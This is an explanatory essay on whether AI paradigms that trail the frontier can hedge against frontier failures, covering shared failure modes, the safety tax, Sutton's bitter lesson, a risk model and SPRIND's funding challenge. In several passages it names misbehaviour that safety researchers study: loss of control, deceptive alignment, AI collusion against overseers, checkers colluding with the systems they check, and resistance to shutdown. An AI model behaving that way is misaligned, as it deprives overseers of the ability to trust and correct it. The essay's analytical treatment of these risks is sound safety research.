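# Whether AI Paradigms That Trail the Capability Frontier Hedge Against Anything

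## What it means for a lagging kind of AI to be a hedge

Nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are built the same way. Developers start with a large neural network, a program made of layers of connected units in which every connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. They first pretrain the network by running enormous amounts of text (and often images and sound) through it and adjusting the weights when its predictions are wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. Developers then refine the network in post-training, in large part by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others, based on human ratings or on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

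The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the methods that produce them. A *paradigm* is a basic way of building AI, including what a system represents, how it learns and what its makers train it to do. Chatbots from two rival companies are different products of one paradigm, but there are others. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to work on "world models", which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions instead of only predicting the next word. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In July 2026, Next Frontier AI (2026), a German competition for new approaches, selected ten teams. Some are working on world models or on systems that keep learning from every interaction, and others on models that learn from the weights of other neural networks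 instead of from text. Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing any goals.

These alternatives trail the frontier at general-purpose work. A *lagging paradigm* is one whose best systems are clearly less capable than frontier systems at the tasks in question. The definition depends on the tasks because a program that is hopeless at conversation can be excellent at checking proofs.

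People fund a weaker kind of AI mostly in the hope that it will not stay weaker. The German innovation agency SPRIND (2026), for example, wants its competition to produce at least three European frontier labs and ruled out incremental improvements to existing architectures. The second reason is safety, because a system built differently might not go wrong in the same way. If so, work on it could be a *hedge*, something that lowers the expected loss if the main bet, here the frontier paradigm, goes wrong.

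The opposing view, the *parity claim*, is that an alternative paradigm reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it reaches or comes near capability parity. Capability parity means doing the relevant tasks about as well as the frontier at a similar cost. Supporters of the claim cite the "safety tax", which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing the safer system. They also cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the thesis that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge.

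### Boilers, stoves and alarms

Suppose a house has a gas boiler whose pump and controls run on mains electricity. A power cut is a *failure mode* of the boiler, a condition under which it is liable to fail. A backup electric heater doesn't protect the owner against a power cut, because the cut stops both the heater and the boiler. This is a *shared failure*, in which two systems fail together from a common cause. A wood stove is a worse heating system than either, since it warms only one room and somebody has to carry the logs. But it is a hedge against a power cut, because the things that stop a stove, such as wet wood or a blocked chimney, have nothing to do with the electricity supply.

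Now suppose the boiler leaks carbon monoxide. The stove doesn't help, however well it burns, because the boiler can still poison a warm house. An alarm would help, even though it can't heat anything.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate how much shared failure matters. They suppose that there are ten safety measures, each with a one in ten chance of failing, and that harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the measures always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single measure. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails along with everything else. This advice also applies to whole paradigms, provided that the unusual paradigm is good enough to count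 as a layer of protection, which the parity claim puts in doubt.

### What the hedge is against

The loss that most worries people in AI safety is a catastrophe caused by misaligned frontier systems, whose behaviour conflicts with what their developers, their users or society intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses "loss of control", in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some think it implausible. It matters for hedging because the failed system would keep acting and could keep doing harm.

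A lesser failure may hit many deployed systems at once without any of them escaping control. The usual comparison is with farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) face this risk when they run on the same underlying model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that one hostile prompt or unusual case can make them all fail, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. Models with different brand names can also share weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure how many distinct attacks it takes to break a given share of a pool of models. By their estimates, fewer are needed when the models have all learned from the outputs of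 one stronger model.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their collective decisions can get worse even without a failure that hits every user at once, and even though the algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) includes the reply that a single package combining different algorithms can do at least as well as the same algorithms running separately, and often better, so decision-makers need not each use a different system. Either way, someone has to build the different algorithms, and a lagging paradigm could supply one of them.

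The third loss is that frontier progress may stall, which differs from the first two because nothing breaks. In one of four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD prepared for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capabilities level off because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, computing power or investment runs short, or no major new algorithm appears. The OECD's precedent is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. The scenario is based on evidence from before December 2025, and frontier models have kept improving since, but a stall remains possible. If one happened, an alternative would be worth having for what it might become, and its failure modes would hardly matter.

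Lastly, frontier models can be withdrawn, as two were in June 2026. The US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that both models returned at the end of the month.

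This episode gives only weak support to the case for paradigm diversity. Anthropic's other models stayed on throughout, so a customer who lost Fable 5 could move to an older model of the same kind. A different paradigm would be a useful hedge only if an order, or the discovery of a deep flaw, made every model of that kind unusable at once.

### Substitute, checker, fallback, reserve

An alternative can also do quite different jobs, and how capable it must be depends on the job.

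A *substitute* does the frontier system's work in its place. This is the most demanding role, because the frontier system is also available and users compare the two directly. A *checker* judges the outputs or proposed actions of a stronger system. It can be much weaker than that system if judging work is much easier than producing it, which is often the case. But Dung and Mai include among the general failure modes of safety techniques cases where evaluating a task is about as hard as doing it, and cases where the checker colludes with the AI system it checks.

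A *fallback* takes over essential work when people switch off or distrust the stronger system. It may do the work slowly and badly, as long as the hospital or the power grid keeps running. But it depends on someone being able to switch the stronger system off, which people can no longer do in a loss-of-control scenario. A fallback can help before that point, because operators who have one will be more willing to shut the stronger system down while they still can.

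A *reserve* is an alternative that people keep alive because it may later overtake the frontier paradigm or because they may need it as a replacement. Dung and Mai give an example. Nobody yet knows whether today's training methods will produce systems that resist being shut down. If they do, having a training method that makes such resistance less likely would be a great advantage, and some researchers are developing one. The reserve needs little capability today, but it needs people who understand it and time to make it capable enough after the problem becomes visible.

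One paradigm may fill several of these roles. Dung and Mai describe Scientist AI both as an alternative to agents and as a guardrail on them. It could well be a poor alternative but a good guardrail.

### A simple model

The following formula is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Its use is to show which quantities the disagreement is about.

risk reduction = F × a × u × (1 − c)

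Here F is the chance that the frontier paradigm fails dangerously; a is the chance that the alternative is then capable enough for its role; u is the chance that, where the failure occurs, the alternative is in place and people or machines act on it; and c is the chance that the alternative fails too. The probabilities a, u and c are each conditional on the events before them, so the product is the probability that the frontier paradigm fails dangerously and the alternative averts the harm.

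With F at 0.10, we can compare a substitute that has little chance of being good enough with a checker that has an even chance but shares more of the frontier system's weaknesses.

| Alternative | F | a | u | c | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Substitute with no shared failures | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Checker | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
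| Checker with mostly shared failures | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The checker reduces the risk from 10% to 8.5%, while the substitute reduces it only to 9.92%. Making the substitute perfectly independent would hardly help, because a is so small. To match the checker, the substitute would need an a of about 0.375. For substitutes, this so far favours the parity claim. The checker would do better than the substitute unless it failed along with the frontier system at least about 97% of the time. But this doesn't justify taking c for granted. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that language models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

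The formula treats F as fixed, but a developer who trusts a checker may release a model they would otherwise have held back out of caution. This could make the checker harmful on balance. With the numbers above, the checker's entire benefit disappears if false confidence raises F from 10% to a little under 12%.

A u of 0.5 is generous for the substitute. A safe AI system can make the world safer only by leading people to stop running the dangerous kind. A safe system in one company's data centre does not watch a dangerous one in another's, block its actions, or take away its access to computers and money. If a single remaining frontier system can cause the catastrophe, then u for a substitute is close to zero until the substitute has displaced them all. If u is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the 0.08 points shrink to 0.0016.

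The value of partial displacement depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose ten developers run frontier systems and nine of them switch to a different paradigm. If each frontier system had an independent 1% chance of causing disaster, the total risk falls from about 9.6% to 1%, so partial displacement is worth a great deal. If the 10% risk instead comes from a flaw in the paradigm itself, which all ten systems share, the tenth developer's system still has that flaw and the risk stays at about 10%. People who want a different paradigm usually have the second case in mind.

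In *The second system problem*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight considers whether a safe and sufficiently powerful "guardian" AI could police other AIs. If the measures that make the guardian safe also make it slower or less clever, it loses to the first rival built without them. Its owners must then have it stop anyone else from building such a rival, hope that its head start is too long for anyone to catch up, or hope that safety turns out not to reduce effectiveness. The first option requires enormous power over other people, the second requires a lead over the frontier, and the third amounts to capability parity.

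The problem of the tenth developer also applies to a checker. A checker protects only where somebody has installed it and heeds it, so one company that leaves it out can still cause the disaster. But a checker is easier to adopt than a substitute, because the tenth developer can add it without giving up the frontier model.

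## The argument that only systems near the frontier count

The substitute in the worked example above removed almost no risk, mainly because it had so little chance of being good enough. Supporters of the parity claim think that this result is general. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI catastrophe would come from the most capable systems in existence.
2. Companies, consumers and governments choose the most capable system they can get.
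3. Alternative paradigms stay behind the frontier.
4. So hardly anyone uses an alternative where a catastrophe could start, and it makes no difference that the alternative would fail in other ways.

Someone who accepts all of this can still believe that a very different kind of AI would have very different weaknesses, but nobody would be relying on that system.

### Where the danger lies

The claim that catastrophe comes from the frontier is plausible for loss of control. A system can't escape the people in charge of it unless it can outwit or outpace them, and the most capable systems will reach that point first. Dung and Mai note that the AI systems of 2010 could not have caused a catastrophe.

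But how dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other systems. Suppose that a certain level of skill at breaking into computers is enough for a disaster. Frontier systems will reach that level first, but many lagging systems may reach it within two years, and they will be just as dangerous unless defences have improved by then. Defences may well have improved, since defenders can use the frontier systems. A flaw shared by thousands of ordinary AI agents in banks and hospitals could also do damage by disabling them, even if none of them ran on a frontier model.

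The premise that only systems near the frontier count therefore holds best for the first system to cross a dangerous threshold, and less well for the years afterwards. But this does little to help the case for a substitute that trails the frontier, because if dangerous capabilities spread to weaker systems, someone would have to persuade even more developers to switch.

### The safety tax

People don't always choose the most capable system they can get. Many pick a smaller model because it is cheaper or faster, and a bank may pick the one its regulator will accept. But it is hard to deny the weaker claim that a developer who accepts a high safety tax, meaning a large loss of performance or increase in cost for the sake of safety, will lose customers to one who doesn't. Dung and Mai treat people's unwillingness or inability to accept this tax as a failure mode in its own right. Their example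 is a policy of building only 2010-level AI, which would be safe, but which too many people would gain from breaking. They add that even a system with a mathematical guarantee of safety protects nobody if it performs too badly for anyone to use.

Dung and Mai assess seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven failure modes, of which the safety tax is one. The other six are conditions under which a technique might stop working:

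- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Deceptive alignment appears early in training, which means that a system pretends to share its developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with each other against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment occurs, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging a task is not much easier than doing it.
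- A system generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way, for example by behaving well only in situations that resemble the training.

Their verdicts come out as follows.

| Technique | How it works | Safety tax | Other failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge outputs, and training rewards the ones they prefer | Low | Five (all but collusion) |
| AI feedback | An AI system judges outputs against written principles | Low | All six |
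| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Low | All six |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and alter it | Low | Two (deceptive alignment, dangerous generalisation) |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | Five (all but deceptive alignment) |
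| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then train a stronger one on the results | High | One (dangerous generalisation) |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | High | None clearly; two uncertain (capability jumps, collusion) |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation need few extra resources because they fit the standard recipe of pretraining followed by adjustment. They share five failure modes for the same reason. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those failures by departing from the recipe, but this makes them need more resources. If this holds generally, anyone who wants an independent safeguard should expect it to need more resources too, which counts against alternative paradigms.

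The table records Dung and Mai's judgements about each technique, though, not measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their discussion doesn't always match the table. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as free of both. Going by the text, it has three of the six failure modes instead of one. The text also lists extreme capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI, which the table leaves open.

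Representation engineering doesn't fit the pattern. It has few failure modes and the table lists its alignment tax as low, although Dung and Mai elsewhere call the tax moderate. One exception matters when there are only seven techniques. Developers add representation engineering to a frontier model, so some independence may come with a low tax for an add-on even if the tax is high for a replacement.

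Dung and Mai expect private frontier labs to refuse a high safety tax for fear of falling behind. They suggest that publicly funded missions with substantial resources could bear it instead. Public funding can cover the development of a safer system, but a company or army that uses it would remain at a disadvantage to rivals with better systems. The government would also have to subsidise the safer system's users or restrict the alternatives, so a hedge of this kind depends on the law at least as much as on the paradigm. Dung and Mai do call for political action to make people more willing and able to bear the tax.

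### Sutton's bitter lesson

People who expect alternatives to stay behind often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. The essay describes a mistake that recurs throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and much more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. The hand-built program stops improving, and a general method that can use the extra computation overtakes it.

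Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entries that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep neural networks later used even more computation and even less built-in knowledge. Computer vision programs used to search images for edges and simple shapes. Modern networks start with only a few general assumptions and do far better.

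Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods, above all search and learning, and let the machine discover the rest. His conclusion is a serious problem for any paradigm whose safety depends on people writing down how the world works, including some neuro-symbolic systems, but it doesn't count against alternatives that, like frontier systems, learn from data and improve with more computation.

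The history of chess and Go doesn't favour whichever method is ahead. In both games, most of the early effort went into the approach that lost. The lesson is that methods that exploit computation win. The conclusion that today's paradigm will win follows only if nothing else will exploit computation better.

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models are only partly a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, he said, but they also build in a lot of human knowledge by learning from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

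Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into that approach. Patel's position has held up better so far, since developers have kept applying reinforcement learning to language models and the models have kept improving. Sutton also said that the bitter lesson was an observation about one period of history and need not hold for the next 70 years.

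Sutton has since acted on his view. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he left the company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the new lab's founders, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he has no rival system to show yet, so his paradigm is a reserve for now. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* ("Turing Award winner Richard Sutton"), reported his admission that nobody can yet implement his proposed design in full and that general AI might be 5, 10 or 20 years away.

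### The hardware lottery

Another reason to doubt that the leading paradigm is the best one is that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery". Neural networks once lost out because the processors of the time were bad at the calculations they need, but they now have the advantage, and manufacturers design chips specially for them.

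Hooker's example of a recent loser is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts make up a whole. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but performance collapsed on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use, because engineers had optimised those chips heavily for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, by Hooker's figures, so manufacturers prefer to design for models that already have paying customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. They might prove better than today's models in the long run, but they lack efficient hardware.

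So a paradigm can be behind without being worse, but that doesn't mean it will catch up. Hooker explains that alternatives stay behind because each generation of specialised chips makes it more expensive to leave the mainstream. A customer comparing two systems has no reason to care why one is slower, but a funder does, because money might close a gap caused by hardware but won't fix a bad idea.

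In a later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker disputes the assumption that more computation reliably gives better AI. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), Hooker found a trend towards better small models across two years of entries to a public leaderboard. Hooker also points out that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training, reliably predict only its error in pretraining. They are much worse at predicting how well it will do useful tasks.

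This supports alternative paradigms less than it seems to. The comparisons are between newer small models and older large ones, so they show that methods have improved, and developers can use most of the improvements in large models too. The improvements Hooker credits also belong to the current paradigm. They include training models to follow instructions, training them on people's preferences and having them reason step by step. Small companies building ordinary language models therefore have more reason to be encouraged than people building a different kind of AI.

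Scaling also takes practical skill. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post by a researcher who trains models, describes scaling as the foundation of the entire AI industry but harder than people think, with many details that practitioners understand better than theorists do. Researchers developing a new paradigm would have to start without most of that experience.

### What a small trial can reveal

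A funder looking at an alternative paradigm usually sees a small prototype. If the prototype does worse than a small standard model, whether the funder should give up on the paradigm depends on whether the standard design's advantage stays the same as both get bigger.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a case where one design has already replaced another. Until 2017, a leading design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it. The transformer, introduced that year, can look back directly at any earlier word that fits in its input. Nearly all frontier language models are now transformers.

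Their measure is the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the number of times more computation the old method needs to match the new one. If C is the computation spent on the old method and f(C) is the gain, then

performance of the new method with C / f(C) = performance of the old method with C.

A gain of 10 means the new method does as well with a tenth of the computation. Earlier estimates treated the gain as a fixed number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it change with C.

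Researchers trained LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million, tuned the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) for both, and fitted curves to the results. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Based on the curves, the gap in computation is about 77 times at the scale of notable models in 2017.

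They also built a "retro" transformer without several improvements introduced since 2017. It was less efficient than a modern one by a roughly constant factor, so the benefit of those improvements did not grow with scale, unlike the benefit of the change of architecture.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 2023 and estimate that training had by then become 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. The move to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounts for another 3.7. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared in logarithmic terms, where the two changes make up 88% of the total. The benefit of both depends on scale.

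Part of this supports the view that alternatives stay behind. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at that pace, a series of transformers would gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, even if nobody improved the transformer. A design that scales badly therefore falls further behind as budgets grow.

The same result means that a good alternative can look bad in a small trial. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important innovation may look modest at small scale, and that some might even make small models worse. In an invented example, an alternative needs 3.2 times as much computation as a transformer at 10^16 arithmetic operations, 2.5 times as much at 10^17, and twice as much at 10^18. A funder who ran only the last trial would see a system half as efficient as the standard one and might well stop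 there. But if the trend held, the alternative would draw level at 10^21 operations and need only 0.4 times as much computation at 10^25. Running all three trials would reveal the trend, but not whether it would continue over the seven factors of ten between 10^18 and 10^25.

Gundlach and colleagues' own figures need the same caution. No model in their experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation that depends heavily on the slope of the LSTM curve. They may also have underestimated the LSTM, because they found very little research on how to scale it, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. Researchers long believed that a simple training method called SGD was inherently worse for transformers than the usual method, until better settings nearly closed the gap. Any new paradigm will have the same disadvantage when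 tested against frontier systems, for which researchers have already found good settings.

### Can anyone steer towards a safer paradigm?

If a promising alternative exists, governments and donors might try to push it to the frontier. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one participant doubted that anyone could make such a paradigm competitive enough, and preferred other measures that seemed more likely to work.

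A second participant turned this doubt into a general argument. When a technology harms the public but greatly benefits its users, reformers sometimes propose developing a fundamentally different one that does the same job but is slightly less competitive. The participant thought these reformers overestimate how much anyone can steer technology, and that it is usually better to reduce the harm directly, add safeguards or restrict the harmful technology. Plastic billiard balls spared elephants, but they replaced ivory ones because they were far cheaper. A third participant answered that the approach had worked rather well for solar and wind power.

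The sceptic and the defender then disagreed about the numbers, partly because they were counting different things. The sceptic put solar at about 2% of the world's energy. The defender put renewables at about 40% in the European Union, but that is a share of electricity and includes hydropower and wind. Most of the world's energy still comes from burning fuel in engines, boilers and furnaces. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is well above zero but far from enough to replace fossil fuels.

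The defender has the better case on cost. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010, and in many places it is now cheaper than electricity from new coal or gas plants.

It is harder to say how much of this fall was due to policy. From 2000 Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels around 50 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price of electricity. Without such payments, few people would have connected panels to the grid, but satellites and remote buildings would have kept a small market going. Panel prices have tended to fall by about a fifth with every doubling of total production, so the extra demand very probably made solar power cheap sooner, though nobody can know by how many years.

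Solar power shows that a lagging technology can catch up, but it is still consistent with the parity claim, because it began to displace coal on a large scale only as it became competitive on price.

Solar power also differs from AI in several ways. A kilowatt-hour is the same whether it comes from coal or sunlight (storage aside), so a solar company had only to lower its price. A different kind of AI has to match the capabilities of frontier systems, which keep improving. Solar had decades to catch up, and coal power did not become ten times better in that time. Each coal plant that closes also reduces emissions a little, while a partial switch to a safer AI paradigm may achieve almost nothing.

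The history of asbestos and leaded petrol suggests that laws can curb a technology that competition would keep in use. Governments restricted both even though they were useful and cheap. But governments acted after the harm was well known, and people who kept using asbestos could not undo the benefit of the restrictions to everybody else.

### Which roles the argument reaches

All of this counts most heavily against a substitute, because every shortfall in performance is a reason not to switch.

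The argument that only systems near the frontier count is weaker when the trailing system is used as a checker, because a company can add a checker to the best model available. Frontier models may still advance so far that the checker can no longer assess their output, but that has to be judged for each task, and a general lag in capability doesn't settle it.

A fallback has even less need to match frontier systems. It only has to work better than paper and telephones, and that standard does not rise as the frontier advances.

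Anyone who expects a reserve paradigm to overtake the frontier has to explain how it will catch up with systems that have better chips, more tuning and growing budgets. The argument is weaker against a paradigm kept as a possible replacement. One participant in the online discussion argued that labs would take warning signs of misalignment more seriously if they had another technology to switch to, because they would give up less by acting on them. This works only if the alternative is close enough to ready when the signs appear.

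Another participant replied that even a research programme that would take humans decades might be worth starting now, because it would give future AI systems a definite project to complete. This is more plausible than it used to be, since AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. But frontier models would then be building their own replacement, and anyone who had stopped trusting them would have to check the result very carefully.

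## Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge and the gap in money

For a paradigm to overtake the frontier, someone must fund it while it is still behind. The German agency SPRIND is trying to provide that funding through its Next Frontier AI Challenge, which has €125 million for approaches that depart from today's leading models. That is a large sum for a public research competition but tiny compared with what frontier developers spend.

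### How the competition works

SPRIND announced the Challenge on 3 December 2025 at EurIPS, an AI research conference in Copenhagen, and took applications until 1 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, applicants could not propose to make minor improvements to the transformer, rebuild an existing model, adapt one to a special field, make one slightly cheaper to run, or rely mainly on scale. They could propose new architectures, world models, neuro-symbolic systems, or a replacement for the usual sequence of pretraining and human feedback.

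Each team also had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in at least one important measure, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to learn continuously. Applications came from more than 30 countries. On 17 July 2026, SPRIND (2026) named the ten teams chosen by an international jury: three from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy.

| Stage | Length | Teams | Maximum per team | Total |
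|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | 9 months | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |
| All | 24 months | | €26.5 million | €124.5 million |

SPRIND rounds the total to €125 million and takes no shares in return. In the first stage, a team must produce technical evidence for its idea, such as a report, experimental results or signs that the design improves in a new way as it grows. In the second, its engineering must be ready for production. By the end of the third, it should have a working prototype of a frontier system, applications that users are testing, and the documents investors will want.

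The documents matter because the Challenge can't pay for a frontier lab. SPRIND intends to help each of the three winners raise about €1 billion from public and private investors in autumn 2028, though its *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) says "up to" €1 billion. None of this money is in the Challenge's budget. Some of it might come from public funds, since the European Investment Fund is raising €15 billion for growing companies, but the winners will have to persuade the investors themselves.

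According to The Next Web, SPRIND reasons that European teams would lose on cost and speed if they copied the leading labs, but that when the paradigm changes, knowing the new approach early should matter more than having the most capital. This is plausible for the first experiments. It is less plausible once an approach starts to work, because the team that found it then needs a great deal of computation and richer rivals can read its papers.

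### Three of the bets

One team, presumably Weight Space Labs judging by its name, is building a model that learns from the weights of other neural networks. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers have published them for an enormous number of networks. A model trained on many sets of weights might learn which patterns go with which abilities. It could then generate good weights for a new network directly, avoiding much of the long process of training from scratch.

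SPRIND describes the goal as a leap in the efficiency of large language models, so success would make the frontier paradigm more efficient and might not replace it. The new networks could also inherit weaknesses from the networks that supplied their training data, which would make them a poor hedge against those weaknesses.

Continual learning is a bigger departure. A frontier model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can use information from an earlier conversation only if a program stores it and supplies it again. Changing the weights during use is hard because new learning tends to overwrite old learning. SPRIND is backing systems that adjust their world models in real time with every interaction. These systems would avoid the limitation of fixed weights but make pre-release testing less reliable, because a system that keeps learning may behave differently after developers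 have tested it.

Other work in the Challenge applies AI to time series, which are streams of measurements from machines and other physical systems. A model might predict a turbine's temperature a few minutes ahead, for example, which could be valuable even if the model can't hold a conversation. Such models might also reduce risk without competing with frontier models. Hypothetically, if an AI agent ran a power station, a separate model trained only on sensor readings could raise an alarm when the turbine stopped behaving as the agent's reports implied.

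### What the frontier costs

The "cost of training a frontier model" often refers to the final training run, which produces one released model. A year's research computing costs much more because it also covers experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Data-centre investment is larger still, but it pays for buildings and chips that last for years and serve many customers. The comparisons below use an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. At that rate, the whole Challenge is worth about $143 million, and a winning team can receive up to about $30 million.

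*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts estimates of the cost of final training runs from the database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. In data to July 2026, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates include the cost of the chips only for the share of their lifespan that each run used. If the figure is $300 million, one run costs twice as much as the whole Challenge and ten times as much as a winning team can receive.

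How fast this cost is growing is uncertain. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 3.5. A tenfold rise since GPT-4 is only about a doubling each year. The lower figure may be too low because developers have become more secretive, and a database can include only runs that something is known about.

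The final run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies they used stock-market filings:

- MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, with about 23% going to final runs.
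- Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, with about 12% going to final runs.

MiniMax's $141 million is almost exactly the value of the whole Challenge. So a company can train respectable models of the standard kind for the sum that Germany is dividing among ten teams over two years. But MiniMax had leaders to follow, and Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn from publications and rumours or train on a stronger model's outputs. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. They are cautious about this explanation because Z.ai's spending doesn't fit it well and three companies is a small sample. A team with a new paradigm can borrow data and some engineering from the frontier, but it has to find out for itself which versions of its design work.

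Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, based on press reports of the company's projections. The filings for Anthropic's 2026 share sale give newer figures but combine the two categories. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026). The total for all of 2023 was $433 million.

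At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend the Challenge's whole budget in about 32 hours. OpenAI's spending is at a similar level. By Epoch AI's count, it has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Like Anthropic's figure, this covers computing for customers as well as research.

Customers now pay for much of this. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, against operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). An alternative with nothing to sell depends on grants and investors. The gap will probably widen, because Anthropic has committed to much more spending. By 10 November, its purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic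 Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

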